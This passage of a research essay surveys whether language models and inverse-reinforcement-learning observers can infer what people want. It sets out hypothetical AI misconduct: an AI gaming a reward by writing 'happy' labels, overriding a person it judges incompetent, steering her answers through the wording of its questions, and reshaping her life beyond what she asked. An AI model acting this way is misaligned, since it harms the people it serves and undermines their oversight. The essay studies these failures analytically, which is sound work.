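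The models' interpretations were much closer to people's. Liu and colleagues explain both results by the models' assumption that people are more rational than they are. People also assume that others are rational when they interpret their choices, so a model can misjudge what people do and still agree with them about what someone else's choice means. With the shocks, people's answers departed further from the rational theory, and GPT-4o's were closer to people's (0.87) than to the theory's (0.74 at best). The models may therefore share some human habits of interpretation that the theory leaves out.

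Jern and colleagues published their experiment in 2017, so the models' training data could have included it. To keep the models from repeating the published ranking, Liu and colleagues had them compare two choices at a time, for a total of 1,081 comparisons, and shuffled the items, the options and the order of presentation. These precautions were sensible, but they could not prevent a model from using the theory of choice that Jern and colleagues had explained in their 2017 paper.

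A more important limitation of the gambling task, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they did not ask human participants to predict the same choices. In an earlier study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, people underestimated how much risk influenced others. GPT-4o's error may therefore be partly one that people make too, and the results do not show whether it predicts strangers' choices better or worse than people do.

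Neither task required a model to recognise a mistake. Someone can rank all 47 choices of sweets correctly while assuming that everybody chooses well. People drop that assumption when they judge the friend who wants to save and doesn't, but these results don't show whether a model would drop it in the same cases.

### What newer models choose for themselves

Liu and colleagues tested five models in 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them. Several studies of newer models instead examine how the models themselves make choices. Those choices matter here if a model judges people by simulating their decisions, because it could misjudge people whose decisions depend on different things from its own.

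Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard and a premium version of the same product. They described the purchase sometimes as a treat and sometimes as a routine replacement. People are more likely to buy the premium version when they think of it as a treat, and every model showed the same pattern. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when it was described as a treat.

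Sun and colleagues tested a theory that a person who thinks of jam as a treat pays more attention to its quality and less to its price. They measured both effects in ten models with five kinds of cue, varying the prices and descriptions slightly. Both effects went in the predicted direction in only 26 per cent of the 50 combinations of model and cue. This is about what chance would produce, even though the measurements were precise and each model responded consistently to price and quality. They conclude that the models reach human-like choices by a different process. That conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because they took the human pattern from the theory and earlier studies and did not test new participants alongside the models.

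*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about choices that depend on past results. The models' overall choices resembled people's, but mainly because the models gave too much weight to the latest outcome. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but that the most advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally instead.

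A model that chose rationally could still be a good judge of people who don't, just as a bank adviser doesn't have to overspend to understand customers who do. But studies of a model's own biases cannot establish that it would recognise those biases in someone else. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) urges caution about using language models in place of human participants for a related reason: their risky choices differ systematically from people's.

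### Centaur and prediction without a verdict

A system can predict choices without any concept of wanting. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), researchers trained a small language model on calculations and used its internal representations to predict how people gamble. The predictions were best when each number appeared in the calculations as often as it does in everyday life.

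The most ambitious system of this kind is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents it as a model of human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. It was trained to predict only the participants' responses, such as which button they pressed, and not the instructions around them.

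Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. Their measure converts roughly into the probability that a model gave to each response a participant made. This averaged about 64 per cent for Centaur, 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training, and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from those it was trained on, including one on logical reasoning.

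Centaur's training did not assess whether participants had chosen well. If many people prefer a certain $5 to a gamble worth $6 on average, Centaur learns to predict that they will take the $5. Its score would be the same whether they made a mistake or value certainty.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur in trying to explain how people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They prompted another model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how participants chose. According to its description, people took the product with more good ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the choices better than three existing theories but worse than Centaur.

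The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the new model had not. In these cases, participants had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, the new model fitted as well as Centaur did. Centaur's predictions helped them find this explanation but did not provide it. The explanation describes how people weigh the experts' ratings, but it doesn't establish whether weighing them this way is careless.

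Critics dispute how much Centaur has learned about people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose a participant picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, then the right-hand one 50 times because it has started to pay better. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" is right 98 times out of 99, but a series of choices generated by that rule would never switch machines.

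Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game like this and fed its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and on some runs it didn't adapt at all. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting the choices in this game but adapted more realistically. The comparison used choices from a standard learning model instead of real people, so it is weaker evidence than their other two tests.

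In one of these tests, people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task and explored about as much on average. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. These findings can both be true, because similar averages can hide different patterns of choice. The other test was a card-sorting task that Centaur had not been trained on. Centaur made far more errors than people and predicted their behaviour less accurately than a model designed for the task.

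Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that this line of research leads to a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mental processes. By contrast, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of participants to develop theories, tested them on ten experiments with real people, and reported that such theories can generalise to humans.

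### Barnett's argument about human values

Unlike Centaur, language models give verdicts when asked. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that they had largely solved the problem of specifying human values. Earlier writers on AI safety had worried that nobody could write a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as people do. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already do this about as well as most people, and that programmers could consult its answers. For example, a programmer would not have to write a rule against paying off the friend's overdraft by selling her late mother's ring, because a language model can identify the problem from a description of the plan.

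Critics replied that knowing what people value differs from being guided by it. Some had always expected a capable AI to learn what people want, and thought the hard part was getting it to pursue that. For example, the clothes shop's program could describe the friend's weakness as accurately as her sister does, and a more accurate description would help it sell her more coats.

Barnett claimed that models can make the judgement, but he accepted that this does not ensure they will act on it. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the judgement must be written out by hand, as Armstrong's attempts to specify it might suggest. It also narrows the remaining problem in simple systems. If a program is allowed to transfer the friend's money only after a language model predicts that she would approve, the prediction affects what happens to her whether or not the model has any aims of its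 own.

Even then, the programmer has to settle much of what counts as "what people value." The friend's acquaintances disagree about whether the wedding presents were careless or dutiful, and a large body of training text will contain both opinions. The model may give one answer if the question describes her as short of money and another if it describes her as generous to her cousins. By averaging the answers, the programmer would in effect decide whose view counts without looking at the acquaintances' reasons.

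### Testing for the judgement behind the story

A model could also give the right verdict on the friend because her story is common. Magazine columns often describe people who run out of money before payday, and usually assume that these people would like to save. A model that had learned only this association would agree with the friend's acquaintances, but it would give the same verdict on a woman who was delighted to spend every penny.

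Researchers could distinguish the two by changing one fact at a time. They would write new cases after the model's training had ended, so that it could not have read them, and show them to people as well as to the model:

| Fact added to the friend's story | How it might change people's verdict |
|---|---|
| She complains about her balance to her closest friend | More confident that she wants to save |
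| She makes the same complaint to a landlord who is asking for the rent | Less confident, since she has a reason to say it |
| She has learned that she has a few months to live | More likely to think the spending is what she wants |
| She has a different name | No change |

The second column is a guess, and participants' answers would replace it. If their confidence that she wants to save fell by 30 points between the first case and the second, the model's should fall by a similar amount. A model that matched people's average answer but didn't respond to these changes would have learned to answer from the story. The researchers could also remove the story by giving both groups only dates and payments.

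*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses changes of this kind to study how models gamble. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The prize might be £2 if this happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds £1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

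The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, but people will pay only a modest sum to play. A model might offer £10 because it has weighed the risk or because people offer about that much in its training data. If the game stops after three tosses, its expected value is only £3. A model that still offers £10 is probably repeating something from its training data.

Asking a model to explain its verdict would be a weaker test, because it has also learned from people's explanations. If it attributes its verdict on the friend to her complaints about her balance, researchers could delete the complaints and ask again. If the verdict stayed the same, the complaints probably didn't produce it. People might fail this test too, since they often misidentify the causes of their own choices. A model that gave the same verdicts as people for reasons neither could report would still have copied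 the judgement, but its explanations wouldn't help anyone check its verdicts.

None of these comparisons would show that the verdicts were correct. Shah and colleagues' simulated agents offer a partial check, because their builders know which rewards and bias they programmed. Researchers could show people and a language model the short-sighted agent's path, ask both what its goal was and what it was doing wrong, and compare the answers with the program. This would test whether people and the model can recover a division between wants and mistakes that a programmer has already made, but not whether the friend has such a division.

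The test also needs a separate part that checks how the model acts, since it may answer every question as the friend's acquaintances would and then not act on those answers. Researchers could give it control of a simulated bank account for the friend in each version of her story, with the same income and bills. If it moved £200 into savings as readily for the woman with a few months to live as for the one who confided in her closest friend, it would not be acting on its verdicts.

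## What happens to a copied judgement in unfamiliar situations

An AI could pass every test built on the friend's story and still go wrong once it had more power over her life. When her acquaintances said that she wants to save, saving meant a few hundred pounds and a little less shopping. Suppose the AI can also find her extra shifts, cancel her holidays and move her to a cheaper town. After two years she has £60,000, but she has no friends nearby. Her acquaintances never considered this case, and the AI has no examples like it to learn from.

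Armstrong expected copied judgements to fail in this way because he thinks people's ability to read one another works only in typical situations. He counts the Star Trek universe as more typical than seventh-century China, since its aliens are slight variations on modern humans. When a commenter asked how he knew the ability would generalise badly, he answered that chess masters had not found it easy to write chess programs, and that those programs could not play other games.

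That answer mainly shows that people can have a skill without being able to write it down. The commenter suggested a closer comparison, a program that learns to play teaching games of Go by watching a master play them. Armstrong asked what such a program would do in positions that never come up between masters, such as after an opponent gives away a piece for nothing. An AI that rearranges someone's life would also create many situations unlike the ones it learned from.

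### An alien who studies people

Armstrong imagines an alien trying to learn how human minds work, to show how badly an intelligent observer could go wrong. She notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them, which fits the praise.

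Correcting her is difficult. If we explain her mistake calmly and in private, she ignores us, and may politely agree because she thinks calm agreement means nothing. If we make an emotional speech in public, she can tell it is staged. She correctly concludes that people are insincere when they put on a public show of their private opinions, which makes her even harder to correct.

Armstrong distinguishes two claims. The strong claim is that no observer could learn an alien theory of mind, even with unlimited time. The weak claim is that a clever observer with plenty of data could not learn it in a reasonable time. He defends the strong claim with his theorem, arguing that even a simulation of every particle in a brain would not include the assumptions needed to infer preferences from it. The story of the alien illustrates the weak claim but doesn't prove it.

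One reader suggested that the alien could find facts that people have a reason to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This would help her with facts, but she would still have to assume that people who are honest in private about where they were last night are also honest in private about what they want. Another reader rejected Armstrong's starting point, because some people use strong emotion to say things they would otherwise hold back.

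A third commenter proposed ignoring what creatures say and watching how they spend energy. Energy is always scarce, so an observer who can predict where aliens' energy goes will learn something about what they want, whether they hunt, farm or build solar panels. Armstrong replied that this method needs a very good model of their irrationality. An alien who applied the method to us without one would see us passing up profitable opportunities everywhere and conclude that we don't want to be rich.

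The commenter answered that people may not have noticed the opportunities. Ants like sugar, but nobody expects every ant within ten miles to set off towards a spill. Armstrong agreed that an observer has to allow for this, but said that the number of assumptions was growing. Suppose a woman keeps £5,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent when another pays 4. She could earn another £150 a year by filling in a form. She may not know about the other account, may not care about £150, or may keep putting the form off. She uses the same energy in all three cases, but she would thank an AI for moving the money in only some of them.

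An AI trained on human writing starts with much more information about people than the alien has. The story is therefore a better warning about systems that learn only from behaviour, or that have to interpret people in circumstances no writer has described.

### Small errors about how someone chooses

The alien was badly wrong about people. An observer who is nearly right about how someone chooses may still be badly wrong about what she wants, depending on the kind of error.

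In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless for an observer who assumes noisy rationality. They supposed that the observer has unlimited data and that the person being observed takes each available action at least some of the time.

| What the observer gets wrong | What he still gets right |
|---|---|
| How reliably she picks her better options (β), provided it is positive | How her wants rank every policy |
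| The exact odds of her choices, though her best action is always her likeliest | Which policies are best for her |
| How much she discounts the future | No guarantee |
| How her actions affect the world | No guarantee |

The first error is harmless because a wrong β only changes the scale of the wants he infers, though the scale would matter if he had to weigh her wants against someone else's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms this result at greater length.

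The second row does not cover the friend, because if her acquaintances are right, her likeliest action is the wrong one.

An observer who misjudges how much a person discounts future money can reach the opposite conclusion about what she likes. Suppose a lender offers a woman £900 now in return for £1,000 next year, and she would pay £5 to avoid dealing with him. If a pound next year is worth 89p to her today, accepting leaves her 900 − 890 − 5 = £5 better off, so she takes the loan. An observer who assumes 91p calculates that the loan alone is worth 900 − 910 = −£10 to her. To explain why she accepted, he has to suppose that she enjoys dealing with the lender.

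A more accurate observer can make the same mistake if the sums are larger. With £90,000 now and £100,000 next year, he only has to assume 90.01p when the true figure is 89.99p. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the functions rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). Any error about the discount or about how actions affect the world, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

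The proof assumes that actions make some difference to what happens, which they nearly always do. It also allows the person to have any reward function, including ones with huge gains and losses that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such functions might avoid the problem, but the observer would then have to be sure that the person's true reward function was not among them.

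Small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can reverse the preferences inferred from it. Suppose β, which measures how reliably a woman chooses the option she values more, is 1. If she values saving 0.01 more than spending, she saves 50.25 per cent of the time. If she values it 0.01 less, she saves 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose count is slightly off could get her preference backwards. This does her little harm if she hardly cares which she does. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly would produce the same percentages, and the mistake could do her a lot of harm.

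### When better models do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also describe a worst case. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as an observer assumes, except that she overvalues the few specific actions the observer sees. The observer's estimate of what she wants can then be almost as wrong as possible. But this requires her to overvalue exactly the actions in the observer's data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

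They then prove that the error stays small under two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it doesn't become more likely again as the reward rises further. On these assumptions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the assumed and actual planner

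where the gap is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between rewards. If c is 1 and the gap is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving the gap halves the bound.

The second assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the first assumption is false in most real problems. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite ways.

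The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues tested short-sighted agents on a grid with five possible moves and a top reward of 3. If the observer assumes a discount of 0.98 when the true figure is 0.97, their formula shows only that the gap between planners is at most 500. The squared error could not exceed 9 anyway, because they considered only rewards between 1 and 4.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. Errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the assumed planner was nearly right, both on the grids and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. For one test they recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed expert play would misjudge where they were trying to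 land. As the researchers made the assumed planner more like the imitation, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

The observer in this test had to find only one number, the position of the pad, whereas Skalse and Abate's observer has to find an entire reward function. Judging the friend probably falls between the two, because her acquaintances already assume a good deal about what people can want.

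They also know what kind of mistake she tends to make, which may matter more than knowing how large it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming noisy rationality made inferences much worse, both in random decision problems and in a driving simulation. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better. An AI that knew the friend was short-sighted could therefore be useful without knowing exactly how short-sighted she was, though Skalse and Abate's result means nobody can guarantee this.

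Even an observer with the right planner may be wrong about what the person would want in unfamiliar situations. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward function will recommend the right policy after the effects of actions change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more positive result for people who are slightly mistaken about their goal. If a reward function close to the true one explains someone's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as that person's own behaviour does, apart from estimation error. This result doesn't cover the friend, because the reward function that best explains the friend's behaviour is a love of shopping, which is far from a wish to save.

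### Working out new wants from known ones

An AI might cope better with new situations if it knew why people want things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people can predict wants that nobody has ever displayed. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants other things, such as to stay healthy.

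His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A system that looked only for rewarding states might conclude that she likes being vaccinated. In fact she wants it because she believes it makes flu less likely. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, as she sees it, to the expected value of some other outcome x.

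Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 20 per cent to 5. The vaccination's impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If the injection itself is worth −3 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 12 to her. The AI can now evaluate things she has never come across. A painless new nasal spray that lowers the risk to 10 per cent would be worth 10. If she were already immune, the vaccination would have no impact and she would be better off without it.

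The same reasoning would help with the friend. If she wants savings to pay the rent, they matter less once she inherits a flat. An AI that had learned only that she wants to save might keep moving £200 into savings every month.

De Font-Reaulx tested none of this. The method works only as well as the AI's information about what people value for its own sake. If someone got vaccinated because her employer insisted on it, an AI that attributed this to a fear of flu would draw the wrong conclusions about the spray. He also claims that human values are not irreducibly complex, but they could still have many separate foundations. His own list of things people value includes national holidays and the survival of the tiger, which are hard to derive from health or comfort.

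Nor does the formula rule out the negated reading, since reversing what Miriam values for its own sake reverses every value calculated from it.

False beliefs raise another difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. If a man wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, the formula gives one answer with his actual beliefs and another with accurate ones. Deciding whether an AI should help him get cigarettes therefore requires a normative assumption about which answer to use.

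### When the usual signs come apart

Sometimes an AI doesn't know what an idea such as "happy" should mean in a new situation. Stuart Armstrong calls the attempt to carry such ideas over *concept extrapolation*, which he explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose an AI learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", and it later gains the ability to change the words. If it had learned to look for the word, it could earn its reward by writing "happy" on pictures of miserable people.

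Armstrong proposes that the AI should notice when two features no longer go together and produce a separate candidate goal for each. Here one candidate rewards smiles and the other rewards the word. Unlabelled examples help the AI decide where to make the split. In another task, the AI learns from pictures of two identical digits, one above the other. If it later sees a zero above a one, it should treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should split them differently.

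The AI then has to choose between the candidates or combine them. One cautious option is to add the logarithms of their scores, so that a very low score on either one sharply lowers the total. If a smile takes 10 units of effort, a label takes 1 and the AI has 100 units available, simply adding the scores leads it to write 100 labels and produce no smiles. Adding the logarithms leads it to put half its effort into each, which wastes effort on 50 labels but still produces 5 smiles.

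This does not work when the candidates are opposites. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked about someone who wants a high bank balance until some irrelevant number, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, reaches a certain size, and a low balance afterwards. All the evidence from before the switch fits both this preference and an ordinary wish for a high balance. Armstrong said that the AI should ignore reversals for which it has no evidence, and that human values don't usually behave like that. Filan kept asking how to program this. Armstrong's suggestions included a preference for simplicity, as well as people's own views about how their wants should change and rules that programmers add by hand, both of which are again normative assumptions.

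Tests of the idea have shown little so far about human wants. Armstrong said that his company, Aligned AI, had published a benchmark using the faces and could separate the features with fairly standard training methods, but he gave no scores. He thought the methods could also be used on CoinRun, a platform game. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right of the level learned to go right, and they ignored the coin when it was moved. In both tasks, the researchers already know which features matter. Armstrong acknowledged that seeing exactly two features in the faces is a human judgement.

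He gives the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as an example of a successful extrapolation. Most people now agree that this was the right way to extend the idea, but they judge it by values that the extension helped to form. An AI that changed people's values while extending them could earn approval in the same way.

### When to ask, and what asking cannot settle

If the AI is unsure, it can ask the person. Armstrong calls this a stopgap for current systems, and thinks the harder problem is making sure the list includes the right candidate. Asking helps little unless the remaining candidates would lead to different actions. It is most useful when, in addition, a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse and the person understands the choice.

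Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that locking away £200 is worth 6 to the friend, and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2. If it asks, and she always knows whether locking the money away would help her, it does so only when it would, and the expected value rises to 4.2. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, the expected value of asking is still 2.76. Acting without asking is better only if she is right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

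The AI's estimate of her competence therefore determines whether it listens to her. If it wrongly concludes that she is right only half the time, it will override her and treat her objections as more evidence of poor judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result about an AI that can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a person. If the person is fully rational, the AI always has reason to stay under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it will do so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than making a single best guess.

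Her answers may also depend on how the question is worded. She might say yes to "Shall I put £200 aside so that you can pay the rent?" and no to "Shall I stop you spending £200 of your own money?", though both describe the same transfer. Asking each question a hundred times would show how much the wording matters, but not which answer to follow, and averaging the answers would not settle that either. An AI that chooses the wording can also determine her answer.

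Sometimes she has no settled answer. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, and so look irrational to the AI. They recommend letting people say when they can't compare the options. This would prevent the AI from mistaking her indecision for incompetence, but the AI would still have to decide what to do with the £200.

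It could choose the easiest option to undo and put the money in an account she can withdraw from at any time. This seemingly cautious choice assumes that she would rather be free to change her mind than be protected from doing so. Someone who wants to save but is bad at it may want the opposite.
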